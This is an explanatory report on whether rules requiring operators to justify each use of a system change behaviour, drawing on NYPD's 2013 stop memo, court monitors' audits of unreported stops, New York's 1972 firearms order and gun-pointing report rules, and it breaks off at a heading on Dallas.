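# Do mandated after-action justifications change how automated systems are used?

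## What a justification rule asks for and how it could change behaviour

A detective who wants to identify someone on a shop's security camera can upload the image to face recognition software, which compares it with a database of photographs and returns a list of possible matches. Suppose the police force requires the detective to enter a case number, pick an offence from a list and type a sentence explaining why the case calls for the search before the software will run. The software stores the entry with the detective's name and the time. Once a month a supervisor reads a sample of entries and can question any of them.

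A justification rule requires a person to record each use of a power or a system and state the reason for it. The operator is the person who decides to use the system and must write the reason. Review means that someone other than the operator reads the reason and has the power to question it. Rules of this general type have spread to automated and AI systems. Virginia's law on licence plate readers, the European Union's AI Act and the FBI's procedures for searching Americans' communications all require officials to document individual uses. Such rules are easy to enact, and they let operators keep using the tool while creating a record of its use.

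It is much less clear whether such rules change what operators do or only what they write down. Few researchers have tested this directly on AI systems. The nearest evidence comes mostly from other settings, such as police street stops, reports on pointing and firing guns, body cameras and antibiotic prescriptions, and from laboratory experiments with automated aids. The rules in those settings differ a good deal in design, which affects what we can learn from them.

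### Four features of a rule

The first consideration is when the operator must write the reason, because this determines how the rule can affect the decision. If the operator writes it before using the system, a detective who cannot think of a sensible reason may decide not to go ahead. If the operator writes it after the use but before seeing the results, it is too late to prevent the use, but the operator cannot yet fit the reason to the outcome. Once the results are in, hindsight can influence the reason. An officer who has found a knife will describe the suspicion that led to the search differently from one who found nothing, perhaps sincerely. A rule that asks for reasons after the results are known can still shape the original decision, but only if the operator thinks ahead to the form or has learned from filling in earlier ones.

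Much of the best evidence concerns reasons that operators write at the moment of use, not afterwards, such as the reason a doctor must type while ordering an antibiotic. Evidence that this kind of prompt works is only indirect support for requiring an officer to complete a report at the end of a shift, even though people often call both "documentation".

Rules also differ in the form of reason they require. Choosing from a menu takes seconds, and auditors can count the answers in bulk. But the menu gives operators ready-made acceptable answers, and an option such as "investigation" fits almost anything. Free text takes longer to write but can include specific facts that a reviewer can check against the case file. It is harder to audit in bulk, and operators can paste the same sentence into every box.

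Rules also differ in who reads the justifications. Under some, no one does unless someone complains. Others have them read by a supervisor, who may share the operator's targets and have little wish to find fault, or by an outside body with no such ties. Colleagues or the public may also see the reasons, which puts the operator's reputation at stake even if no official acts.

Finally, rules with identical forms can differ completely in what happens after an operator gives a bad reason. A reviewer might do nothing, send the form back for correction, order retraining, withdraw the operator's access or start disciplinary proceedings. Published policies are often vaguer about these consequences than about what to write on the form.

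A related design requires a written reason only for an override, when a person decides against an automated system's recommendation. This rule could make operators more careful about overrides. Because following the recommendation requires no writing, the rule could also increase automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking it or to miss what it fails to flag.

### A control without a reason for each use

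United States policy on autonomous weapons controls automated systems without a justification rule. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must then approve it before the military fields it. They verify, among other things, that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that its controls and the training for it allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that a monitoring regime is in place and that lawyers have completed a legal review. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend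 a crewed ship against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Users must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, but no clause requires them to write down a reason for each use. The closest provisions apply to the weapon as a type. Officials must document any finding that it is exempt, and the Pentagon's testing office sets standards for collecting data after fielding.

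Those requirements date from January 2023, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave in March 2026 as the directive's latest revision. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, or by early September, and a review every year. Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the existing approval process into law. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the bill would also require weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records would help an investigator reconstruct an engagement, but the machine makes them, so an operator could comply without ever giving a reason. Outsiders would find even the present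 review hard to assess, because the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### How writing a reason could change a decision

The most familiar explanation is fear of review. An operator who expects a supervisor to read the entry and act if it is poor will avoid uses that are hard to defend. If this fear drives the effect, the effect should fade when supervisors stop reading entries and grow when penalties become more likely.

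Having to write down a reason might also make the operator notice that it is weak, or that a quicker and less intrusive step would be enough. This could work even if nobody reads the entry. But the operator would have to write it before acting, and the effect would probably wear off as writing it becomes a habit.

A justification rule could also reduce use simply because writing takes time, and people do less of something when it takes longer. If so, the content of the form does not matter, and a compulsory two-minute wait would work as well. But delay discourages any use that the operator values little, whether or not that use is proper.

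Operators also learn from a new rule what their superiors expect. The announcement alone may change behaviour before anyone fills in a form, and the change may outlast the form if it becomes the normal way of working. Operators can learn the wrong thing from a rule, for example that routine checks are fine because the menu of reasons includes "routine check".

The records can also matter without affecting the operator who writes them. An auditor who reads a year of entries may find that one unit accounts for most of the weak searches, or that the tool rarely produces anything useful, and managers may then retrain the unit or cancel the contract. These changes happen slowly, so a study that compares the month before a rule with the month after would miss them.

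These explanations can all be true at once. Most evaluations cannot separate them because a typical reform introduces the form, the reviewer, new training and a stern memo from the chief at about the same time.

### A simple model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. An operator goes ahead with a use when

b > w + p·j·s

Here b is the benefit the operator expects from the use, w is the burden of writing the reason, p is the chance that someone reviews the entry, j is the chance that the reviewer then finds the reason lacking, and s is the penalty if so. The values of b, w and s are in the same arbitrary unit. With w = 1 and s = 20, we can compare a weak use with a strong one.

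| Use | b | j | Cost when p = 0.5 | Decision | Cost when p = 0 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3 | 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 6 | Drop it | 1 | Go ahead |
| Strong | 10 | 0.05 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 20 = 1.5 | Go ahead | 1 | Go ahead |

With review in place, the rule removes the weak use and barely affects the strong one, as its designers want. Without review, the form adds the same small amount of work to both uses, and both go ahead. The weak use breaks even when 3 = 1 + p × 0.5 × 20, that is, when p = 0.2, so reviewing more than one entry in five would be enough at these values. The effect depends on the operator's own belief about p, so a department that reviews half of all entries and never mentions it may deter no more weak use than one that reviews none.

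The benefit b is the benefit to the operator, which may have little to do with the benefit to the public. An officer under pressure to produce arrests can put a high value on a weak search. If b for the weak use were 7 instead of 3, the operator would go ahead with it despite the review.

The model leaves out two of the explanations above, making people think and signalling what is expected, because both would work by changing b. A detective who stops to write might realise that the search will add almost nothing. If b drops from 3 to 0.5, the search is no longer worth even the effort of typing a justification, so the rule works even when p is zero. The model does not predict how often this happens, which would have to be measured.

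### How a rule can fail

The same arithmetic shows how operators can satisfy a rule, or escape it, without changing their behaviour in the way the rule intended.

Box-ticking means filling in the required record with stock or empty wording that does not reflect the actual reason. Suppose operators learn which sentence reviewers always accept, and using it lowers j for the weak use from 0.5 to 0.05. The weak use now costs 1.5, the same as the strong one, so it goes ahead. Reviewers still read half the entries, but they can no longer tell weak uses from strong ones.

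In other cases the operator leaves a required form blank, and the use goes unrecorded. Suppose the chance that anyone notices a missing record is 0.05 and the penalty is 40, so that skipping the form costs 2 on average. Recording the strong use costs 1.5, so the operator records it. Recording the weak use costs 6, so the operator skips the form, and still goes ahead with the use because its benefit of 3 exceeds the average penalty of 2. The file then contains only strong uses, and the rule would look like a complete success to an auditor.

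A workaround reaches the same result by a route the justification rule does not cover. The detective might ask a friend in a neighbouring force to run the photograph, or try a free website. Both could comply with the letter of the rule, which makes them harder to punish than a missing form.

Chilling is the opposite failure, in which operators give up uses that would have been justified, to avoid the paperwork or the risk. A minor but proper use with b = 3 and j = 0.05 has a total burden of 1.5 under the original numbers, so it goes ahead. If the penalty rises from 20 to 200, the burden rises to 6 and the operator drops the use. The operator also drops it if the penalty stays at 20 but a longer form raises w to 4, because the burden is then 4.5. Designers who respond to box-ticking with heavier penalties and longer forms may therefore lose proper uses along with improper ones.

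### Why the effect is hard to measure

A justification rule often creates the data that people then use to judge it. Suppose a police unit records all 1,000 of its searches in the year before a new rule. In the year after, it carries out 900 searches but records only 600. The records would show a fall of 40%, although searches fell by only 10%.

Missing records also distort the hit rate, the share of uses that turn up what the operator said they were looking for. Suppose 100 of the original 1,000 searches succeeded, a hit rate of 10%. After the rule takes effect, 90 of the 600 recorded searches succeed, along with 10 of the 300 unrecorded ones. The official hit rate rises to 15%, but the true rate is only about 11%. An evaluator with only the forms would conclude that officers had become far more selective.

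The error can also go in the opposite direction, because record-keeping is often poor before a rule takes effect. If officers recorded 500 of 1,000 uses before the rule and 700 of 800 after it, recorded uses would rise by 40% while actual uses fell by 20%, and the rule would appear to have backfired.

A second count that the operator does not control can reveal unrecorded uses. For street stops, this might be a survey of residents or video footage; for prescriptions, it might be pharmacy records. Automated systems make this easier because software can log every search, whether or not anyone types a reason. Comparing that log with the forms immediately shows which searches have no form. The log does not cover searches on someone else's system, and it cannot show whether the stated reason was the real one.

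Three study designs recur in this field.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign operators to work with or without the rule and then compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would explain is evidence that the rule had an effect. However, operators talk to each other, and those in the comparison group may start to behave as if the rule applied to them, so researchers often assign whole clinics or units instead. Trials are scarce where a court or legislature has imposed a rule on everyone at once.

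In an interrupted time series, a researcher checks whether a long run of data changes at the date a rule took effect. They estimate the level and trend before that date, project them forward, and measure any sudden jump or change of slope. The method needs many observations before the rule and a clear starting date. Its weakness is that rules often follow a scandal or a lawsuit, which may change behaviour even without the rule.

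A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group under the rule. If monthly searches fall from 500 to 380 in a force with the rule, and from 500 to 460 in a neighbouring force without it, the estimate is −120 − (−40) = −80 searches a month. This assumes that searches in both forces would have changed by the same amount without the rule. If the first force passes searches to the second to avoid the rule, the estimate overstates the reduction, because each transferred search counts twice, as a fall in one force and a rise in the other.

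None of these designs corrects for miscounted uses. Even in a perfect randomised trial, if the group under the rule hides some uses and the comparison group has no reason to, the measured difference between them will reflect changes in both behaviour and recording.

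## New York's 2013 order to justify every street stop

The best-studied justification rule in policing covers street stops, which officers make without automated systems. In March 2013 the New York City Police Department (NYPD) told its patrol officers to give their supervisors a written account of why they had made each stop. The department kept a dated record of every stop that officers reported. The political scientist Jonathan Mummolo used those records in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* to compare the days just before the order with the days just after it. Court-appointed monitors have since estimated how many stops officers never reported, which provides an outside check on the records, but only for later years.

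American police may stop a person on the street with less evidence than they need for an arrest. Under the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Terry v. Ohio*, the officer needs reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a crime. To frisk the person for weapons, the officer must also reasonably suspect that the person is armed and dangerous. In New York, the practice is known as "stop, question and frisk".

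During the 2000s the department began treating stops as a sign of productivity, and many officers said that reporting too few could get them punished or damage their careers. In *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, a class action by people the police had stopped, the federal judge Shira Scheindlin (2013) wrote that recorded stops rose from 314,000 in 2004 to 686,000 in 2011. Of the 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012, 88% led to neither an arrest nor a summons. Officers frisked 2.3 million people and found a weapon in 1.5% of the frisks. More than 80% of the people they stopped were black or Hispanic.

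### The tick-box form

New York required officers to justify street stops long before 2013. After each stop, they had to fill in a form called the UF-250, which asked for the time and place, the suspected crime, the grounds for suspicion and the outcome. They gave most of the answers by ticking boxes.

Some boxes on the form could fit almost anyone on a busy street. Officers ticked "furtive movements" on roughly 42% of forms and "high crime area" on roughly 55%. The share of forms that named no specific suspected crime rose from 1% in 2004 to 36% in 2009. An officer who had watched someone hide a gun could tick the same box as an officer who had no reason for the stop, so a reviewer with only the form could not tell the two stops apart.

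The plaintiffs' expert, Jeffrey Fagan, nevertheless used the boxes to estimate how many stops lacked a legal basis. He gave officers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, so a form with only "furtive movements" and "high crime area" ticked, for example, did not count as apparently unjustified. Even so, Scheindlin found that officers had made at least 200,000 stops without reasonable suspicion, and thought the true number was probably far higher, partly because officers did not fill in a form for every stop. In August 2013 she held the city liable for violating the constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and racial discrimination, and ordered the appointment of an independent monitor.

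### The order of 5 March 2013

On 4 March 2013, shortly before the trial began, the plaintiffs asked the court to order a new section on the form, where officers would justify each stop in their own words. They had been asking for this for ten years and did not expect the department to agree. The next day the chief of patrol, James Hall, imposed much the same requirement in a memo to the commanders of all patrol units.

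Officers already had to write the details of each stop in their activity logs, the notebooks they carry on duty, but they did not have to hand those notes in. The department had audited notebooks from about 2008, and the plaintiffs argued that the audits showed officers often left the details out. Hall's memo repeated the duty to write the notes and also required officers, after each shift, to photocopy their account of why they had stopped each person and give it to a supervisor.

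The order therefore meant that someone would read officers' accounts of their stops, which had mostly gone unread before. Officers still wrote them after the stop, when they knew whether they had found anything. Mummolo mentions no fixed penalty for a poor account, so officers had to guess the consequences.

Hall testified that the timing was a coincidence and that the memo copied an earlier one from a patrol borough in Queens. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Darius Charney, called it "gamesmanship pure and simple", an attempt to persuade the court that the department could reform itself. Charney's reading would strengthen the study, because a memo drafted overnight would have given officers no time to change their habits in advance. If Hall was right about Queens, some officers may already have been following a similar rule, and the citywide data would slightly understate the rule's effect.

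### What changed on the day

Mummolo's data covered nearly 3.2 million stops from 2008 to 2015, and the main analysis used the roughly 830,000 in which the officer had listed criminal possession of a weapon as the suspected crime. The hit rate is the share of these stops in which the officer found a weapon. A hit would be hard for officers to fake, whereas an arrest can result from something unrelated to the original suspicion. Before the order, the hit rate averaged about 3.5% and had hardly changed for several years. Most of the weapons were knives, and officers found a gun in fewer than 12% of the successful stops.

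The study is an interrupted time series, and its basic equation for each stop is

weapon = α + τ·memo + s(d) + ε

The variable weapon is 1 if the officer found a weapon and 0 if not, and memo is 1 from 5 March 2013 onwards and 0 before. The variable d is the number of days between the stop and the order, and s(d) is a line or curve, fitted separately on each side of the date, that follows any gradual trend. The constant α sets the starting level, and ε stands for everything else that affects the result. The quantity of interest, τ, is the size of the jump on the day of the order.

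Mummolo estimated τ with several versions of the trend, each with and without controls for year, month, day of the week and the previous day's result. He separately estimated the change in the number of weapon stops per day, using the 100 days on each side of the order.

| Trend in the model | Rise in hit rate (percentage points) | With controls | Change in weapon stops per day | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
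| None | 5.1 | 3.1 | −108 | −61 |
| Straight line | 3.0 | 2.2 | −121 | −56 |
| Quadratic curve | 2.9 | 2.0 | −109 | −50 |
| Cubic curve | 1.3 | 1.0 | −40 | −31 |

Every estimated increase in the hit rate is statistically significant. The estimate of 5.1 compares the averages for the whole periods before and after the order, so it also includes the effects of the Floyd judgment and a change of mayor. The models with trends come closer to isolating the jump on the day of the order. Even the smallest estimate, a rise of one percentage point, is more than a quarter of the original rate. When Mummolo used only the days close to the order, the estimates became less precise, but many remained statistically significant and none was negative.

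The evidence for a fall in the number of stops is somewhat weaker, because the three smallest falls in the table could be due to chance. Across stops for all suspected crimes, the weapon hit rate also rose less, by between 0.1 and 1.7 percentage points from a base of 1.2%.

The hit rate rose because officers reported fewer weapon stops while finding about the same number of weapons. The change in the daily number of successful stops was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the models, but the estimates were imprecise enough to be compatible with a loss of about one weapon a day.

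The jump on 5 March, the day of the memo, suggests that the order caused it, because crime, the make-up of the force and public attitudes do not usually change overnight. With monthly data, a researcher could not have separated the effect of the order from the effects of other events that spring. The trial is the hardest of these events to rule out. It was under way by 18 March, less than two weeks after the memo, and may have made officers more careful. It cannot explain the jump on 5 March, but it could account for part of the rise over the following weeks.

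The order also produced no visible rise in violent crime. Weekly homicides did not jump when the memo was issued, and the annual total fell from 419 in 2012 to 335 in 2013. The data can't show whether homicides would have fallen further if officers had kept making stops at the old rate.

### Why officers changed

The events of 2012 suggest that the order did more than discourage stops by making them more trouble. Weapon stops fell sharply that year, possibly because supervisors eased their demands as public controversy grew, yet the hit rate stayed roughly level. Officers under less pressure to make stops seem to have given up good and bad ones alike. After the order of March 2013, they mainly gave up stops that would have found nothing.

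That difference suggests that fear of review mattered more than the extra paperwork, because fear of review mainly discourages weak stops, while paperwork discourages all stops. Officers also still had a strong incentive to make the stops most likely to succeed, since taking an illegal gun off the street is among the most prestigious things an NYPD officer can do.

Several of the six officers whom Mummolo interviewed by telephone in early 2015 described closer scrutiny after the order. One remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now." Another said that supervisors used to read notebook entries only after a complaint or before a court case, but were now looking for "a reason to penalize us". A third said that officers were staying out of situations in which they would have stepped in a few years earlier. None of the quoted officers said that explaining a stop in writing had made them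 think harder about whether it was justified. The interviews are weak evidence about a force of more than 30,000, because they covered only six people willing to discuss a controversial policy two years later, and those six did not all agree. Their accounts fit the statistical pattern, but the order combined a written justification, review by a supervisor and a signal from the chief, and the study cannot separate their effects.

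The hit rate appeared to rise more in low-crime precincts, in neighbourhoods with more white residents and among white suspects, although these estimates became very imprecise close to the date of the order. Mummolo found no evidence that the order closed the long-standing racial gaps in hit rates.

The order's long-term effects are also unclear. The hit rate stayed high, and seems to have kept rising, until the data ended in 2015, but the number of weapons officers found fell considerably in the months and years after the order. By then the city had lost the Floyd case, and a new mayor and a new police commissioner had taken office, so Mummolo could not attribute either trend to the order. If the order did cause the later fall in weapons found, it deterred officers from making some stops that would have found weapons.

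### Could the missing stops have gone unrecorded?

All of these figures come from forms that officers filled in about their own stops, and the order gave them a new reason not to report stops in which they found nothing.

Mummolo tested for a milder form of manipulation, in which officers still reported failed weapon stops but listed some other suspected crime. Such relabelling should have increased the number of stops recorded for other crimes, but that number fell. Adding failed weapon stops should also have lowered the share of those stops that turned up a weapon, but the share did not change. Nor did stops for other crimes come to resemble weapon stops in details such as the type of place, the suspect's age or whether the officer had noticed a suspicious object. These checks make relabelling very unlikely, but they are little help in detecting stops that officers did not report at all,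 because those stops would be missing from every category.

Mummolo doubted that officers were hiding many stops, mainly because of their incentives. Concealing a stop meant lying to supervisors, which could be riskier than reporting a stop that found nothing, especially in a city with so many cameras. Making a stop and hiding it also took more effort than not making it. The interviewed officers thought uniformed colleagues were less likely to hide stops because people could identify them and complain. When Mummolo looked only at stops by uniformed officers, about 70% of the data, the results were nearly identical.

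The argument about effort is weaker than it looks. An officer does not know that a stop will fail until it is over, and by then the only work left to avoid is the paperwork. The comparison with uniformed officers would reveal underreporting concentrated among plainclothes officers, but it would miss underreporting that affected both groups equally. No one was checking forms against body camera footage in 2013, because the department did not begin its camera pilot until 2017.

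In *Thirteenth Report of the Independent Monitor*, the first monitor, Peter Zimroth (2021), described substantial evidence that many officers had not documented all their stops from 2016 to 2019. Adjusting for the missing reports changed the findings on race. In the reported stops, officers frisked black, Hispanic and other people at similar rates after analysts allowed for the circumstances. When the analysts adjusted for missing reports, black people were 8 to 14 percentage points more likely to be frisked than white people and others.

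The City University of New York ran a more direct test. Mylan Denerstein, Zimroth's successor, submitted the results to the court in *CUNY ISLG Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk* (2025). The researchers sampled body camera recordings from March to May 2022, and retired New York judges watched them to decide whether a stop had taken place and whether it was lawful. At least two judges had to agree. In encounters that officers had labelled as stops or matched with a report, they had failed to report 23% of the people they stopped.

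The judges also reviewed a sample of 622 encounters that officers had classed as low-level, meaning that the person was supposedly free to leave. They found an unreported stop in about 19 of them, or 3%. Officers recorded about 200,000 low-level encounters in the two months, so that rate would mean several thousand unreported stops, compared with about 3,400 encounters that officers had labelled or reported as stops. The estimate is rough because it is based on so few cases. The study could not detect stops that officers had neither reported nor filmed.

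The current estimate for the whole city is lower, with 18% of stops, or more than 5,500, unreported in 2025. The NYPD Monitor explained in October 2026 that its audits had drawn a fixed number of videos from each category, which did not match the mix of encounters on the street. Officers had failed to report 26% of stops in the 2025 sample, and the monitor reweighted the results to reflect the actual mix. On the same basis, the unreported share was as high as 40% in 2022.

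An example with invented figures close to the estimates shows how much of the 2013 result unreported stops could explain. Suppose officers made 300 weapon stops a day before the order and found 10.5 weapons, a hit rate of 3.5%. Afterwards they reported 190 stops and the same number of weapons, so the official rate rose to 5.5%. If 30 of the 110 missing stops still took place, the true rate was 4.8%, and the order still had a sizeable effect. Unreported stops would explain the whole rise only if officers had suddenly begun hiding more than a third of all weapon stops. The monitor's figures show that a share of that size is possible in the NYPD, but not that a force of 30,000 could start hiding that many overnight.

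Unreported stops on the scale the audits found also cannot explain most of the later decline. The monitor's 2025 estimate implies about 31,000 stops in all, reported and unreported, compared with 686,000 reported in 2011. Much of the decline must be real, although the court's reforms and the end of pressure for high numbers probably contributed more to it than the memo did.

Judges in the 2022 study found reported and unreported stops lawful at almost the same rate, 72% and 71%, which suggests that officers were not systematically leaving out the worst ones. But most of the unreported stops in that comparison came from encounters that someone had already labelled or reported as a stop. Such gaps are more likely to come from forgetting the paperwork for the second of two people on a corner than from deliberate concealment. An officer who wanted to hide a stop would label the encounter low-level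 or leave the camera off.

Most likely, the 2013 order caused officers to make fewer weak stops, and unrecorded stops made the improvement look larger than it was. Only an independent count of stops from March 2013 could show how much of the improvement was real, and none of the monitors' audits goes back that far.

### Supervisors who approved almost everything

If fear of review produced the change, the effect should depend on whether supervisors kept finding fault. More than a decade later, they rarely did. Among 1,178 reported stops in the 2022 study, supervisors found that officers lacked reasonable suspicion in 11, while the judges found the same fault in 117. The judges considered 19% of stops unconstitutional when unreported stops and every kind of fault were included.

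The pattern held in the first half of 2025. *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (Denerstein, 2026) reports that front-line supervisors judged 99% of stops lawful, while the monitor's auditors judged 89% of the same stops lawful. The gap was wider for frisks (95% against 73%) and searches (94% against 73%). So supervisors caught at most about one unlawful stop in 11. In the simple model from the previous section, even if supervisors read every report, a one-in-11 chance of criticism and a penalty of 20 would bring the total cost of the weak use to 2.8. That is less than its benefit of 3, so the officer would go ahead.

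Penalties were also rare. The department's own auditors identified 305 unlawful stops in the first half of 2025. Commanders took no action in 97 of those cases and rejected the auditors' finding in 29. They gave instruction in 150, made an entry in a performance feedback system in 21 and imposed formal discipline in eight.

The problems were concentrated in stops that officers made on their own initiative, where a written reason matters most. When officers acted on a radio call, there was already a record of why they had come, and about 97% of stops were lawful. When they relied only on what they had seen, 79% of stops and 53% of searches were lawful. Specialised units, some of which exist to find illegal guns, make most of their stops this way. The Amsterdam News (2026) reported the monitor's finding that 83% of these units' stops in 2025 were lawful, compared with 94% for other officers.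 It also reported that the department had violated court orders by failing to audit stops by one of the units, the Community Response Teams, between 2023 and March 2026.

Consequences for officers briefly became more serious in southern Brooklyn. In December 2024 senior officials called in the area's commanders to explain missing stop reports and other failures that reviewers had found on video. By then, the commanders had removed only one officer from a special team. When they returned in January 2025, reviewers had found similar failures, and the commanders had again responded with little more than instruction and retraining. Before the third meeting, in March, they disciplined or reassigned officers with repeated failings and disbanded one team. Reviewers then found only two encounters, about 1%, in which officers had left out a required stop report or search consent form.

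Reviewers had called the commanders back because their results were poor, so some improvement might have come anyway, and there was no comparison group to test this. The results also show only whether the forms existed, not whether the stops were lawful. In January 2026 senior officials had to recall southern Brooklyn's commanders for a fourth time because they had again stopped disciplining officers with repeated failings.

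## Reports on pointing and firing guns

Officers can leave a street stop off the record more easily than a gunshot, which neighbours hear and which may put someone in hospital. Counts of police shootings are therefore more reliable than stop forms for judging a rule. *Progress toward national estimates of police use of force*, which draws on a 2013 federal survey, found that 96.4% of American police departments require a report when an officer fires a gun. Only about half require one when an officer points a gun at someone without firing. Researchers have studied both requirements, but usually in departments that changed something else at about the same time.

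### New York's 1972 order

On 18 August 1972 the NYPD issued an order that narrowed when officers could shoot. State law allowed deadly force to defend life or to make an arrest for certain violent felonies. The order told officers to try every other reasonable means first and not to fire where they might endanger innocent people. It banned warning shots, as well as shots at or from a moving vehicle unless the people in the other vehicle were using deadly force by means other than the vehicle.

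The same order set up a Firearms Discharge Review Board to investigate every shot. The department's highest-ranking officer chaired it, and it could question the officer who fired, that officer's commander and civilian witnesses before making a recommendation. Fyfe (1978), in *Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion*, counted 2,155 shootings that the board had ruled on by August 1976. The board found 71% of them within the law and department policy, and recommended retraining in 18%, disciplinary action in 8% and criminal charges in about 1%. The department's supervisors were much less critical of street stops in 2022, approving almost all of them.

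Officers already had to report shots before the order. Fyfe, who worked at the city's police academy, used reports that officers had been filing since at least January 1971. An officer who fired within the rules would not face discipline for the shot, but would face charges for failing to report it. Because this duty applied both before and after August 1972, Fyfe's comparison cannot show what effect it had. The department's changes in 1972 were to tighten the limits on shooting and to have a senior board judge each case.

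Fyfe compared the 85 weeks before the order with the 176 weeks after it.

| Weekly average | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who fired | 18.4 | 12.9 |
| – to defend life | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| – to prevent or end a crime | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| – by accident | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| People whom police wounded | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| People whom police killed | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Officers injured in the line of duty | 4.4 | 2.5 |
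| Officers killed in the line of duty | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The number of officers who fired fell by 30%, although the city's homicides stayed fairly level after 1972 and arrests for violent felonies rose every year. More than half of the fall came from officers who had fired only warning shots. Without them, the weekly number fell from about 14.6 to 12.4, or 15%. Shots to prevent or end a crime, usually to stop someone running away, also became rare. The order had restricted these shots most, so the new limits probably caused much of the fall, though officers might have ignored them if no board had been checking. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF, 2020), a policing research group, credits the ban on shooting at vehicles with an "immediate sharp reduction" in shootings, but it was arguing for other cities to adopt the ban, and Fyfe's tables do not separate shots at vehicles from the rest.

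A second directive, in August 1973, comes closer to isolating the effect of review because its only new limit concerned shooting at animals. It also clarified the first order and set up additional review boards for individual areas of the city. Shooting incidents then fell for six months, and the number of officers firing fell for eight, at least as steeply as after the 1972 order. Fyfe had too few observations to test these declines statistically and warned that colder weather might explain part of them.

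The 1972 comparison has a short baseline because the department's records from before 1971 were too patchy to use. The number of officers firing peaked at 210 in May and June 1972 and had already fallen to 175 in July and August, most of which came before the order took effect. Some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Attacks on police by the Black Liberation Army, a radical group, were also most frequent before the order.

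Fyfe thought some officers probably kept firing warning shots after the ban but reported them as accidents. An unexpected number reported that they had tripped on a curb while chasing a suspect and accidentally fired into the air. The board generally recommended discipline for warning shots, but sent officers who had fired by accident to non-punitive retraining. The number of officers reporting accidental shots each week rose by about 0.5, while the number firing only warning shots fell by about three. Even if every additional accident was a disguised warning shot, disguise would explain only about a sixth of that fall. This estimate leaves out unreported warning shots, which Fyfe thought were few because the city was crowded and officers rarely worked alone.

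Even with the board, it was unclear how well the department used its reports. *Evaluation of the New York City Police Department Firearm Training* (Rostker, Hanser and colleagues, 2008) recommended that investigators follow the prescribed report formats more closely and that the department create a formal process for learning from shootings. By then shootings had become much rarer. Fyfe counted 803 incidents in 1972, and NYPD's *Annual Firearms Discharge Report 2010* (2011) gives 92 for 2010. The department attributed the low figure partly to falling violent crime, which meant fewer armed confrontations for police.

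### When an officer points a gun without firing

In presenting *A Multi-Site Study of Firearms Displays by Police at Use of Force Incidents*, Tim Cubitt and a co-author mention research in Dallas and New Orleans showing that officers who display a gun go on to fire it only about 1% to 3% of the time. A department that requires a report for each pointing might collect 30 to 100 reports for every shooting. Officers can't stop to write a justification before drawing a gun, so the requirement can affect that decision only if they have the report in mind.

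The Police Advisory Commission's *Executive Review of Philadelphia Police Department's Pointed Firearm Events* (2020) compared the rules in 13 big cities. Ten required officers to document pointing a gun, while New York, Los Angeles and Philadelphia did not. All ten had officers notify a supervisor and use an existing department form. In nine, only the officer's chain of command reviewed the incident. Chicago added a Force Review Unit, which examined each case within 30 days.

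The details of the rules could matter a lot. Cleveland barred officers from writing stock phrases such as "furtive movement", which New York's stop form had offered as a checkbox, without supporting facts. Dallas required no report when officers pointed guns while serving a warrant or making a felony stop, so the rule did not cover some of their most dangerous work.

In Philadelphia, the lack of a rule became a problem when a driver complained about a 2017 stop. An officer had pointed her gun at the unarmed driver, and plainclothes colleagues had arrived with their guns drawn. The officers filled in force reports about the hold they used to restrain him but didn't mention the guns. Months later, the first officer told an investigator that she had drawn only because the man punched her. The investigator had found video of the incident and concluded that she had pointed the gun without cause.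 The commission noted that such complaints are hard to uphold without video or a written record.

### Departments with and without the rule

*Preventing the Use of Deadly Force* (Jennings and Rubado, 2017) examines whether police departments that require officers to report pointing a gun kill fewer people. It takes the departments' rules from the 2013 federal survey. About 46% of departments had the requirement, according to an article by Jennings and Rubado for Good Authority, a political science website. The data on deaths cover 5,141 fatal shootings from 2000 to 2015, across more than 1,100 city and county departments. They come from Fatal Encounters, a non-profit that catalogues killings by police using volunteers and public records requests. Because the police did not compile the data, a department could not lower its count by leaving out forms.

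Over the 16-year period, departments averaged just under two fatal shootings per 100,000 residents. The rate was 2.3 in New York, 4.6 in Chicago, 5.8 in Los Angeles and above 12 in some cities. Of the policies that Jennings and Rubado tested, only the pointing rule was associated with a significantly lower death rate. They estimated that at least 40 fewer people would have died if the ten departments with the highest rates had required these reports, or about one fewer death per department every four years. Officers in departments with the rule were no more likely to die in shootings.

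Jennings and Rubado suggested that officers learn from the rule that their superiors want to avoid unnecessary force, and that the prospect of paperwork may make them hesitate. They also warned that their comparison did not show that the rule caused the difference. Officials they interviewed suggested that departments most committed to good practice were more likely to adopt the rule. Those departments may also train and supervise their officers better, and the comparison can't fully separate the effects of better training and supervision from the effect of the rule.

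The survey recorded each department's rules in 2013, near the end of the period. A department that adopted the rule in January 2013, as Dallas did, would count as having it, although 13 of the 16 years of deaths came earlier. Late adoption could hide a real effect, but some of the apparent effect may also come from differences that existed between departments before the rule. Testing several policies also increases the risk that one will look significant by chance.

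### Dallas before and after 2013

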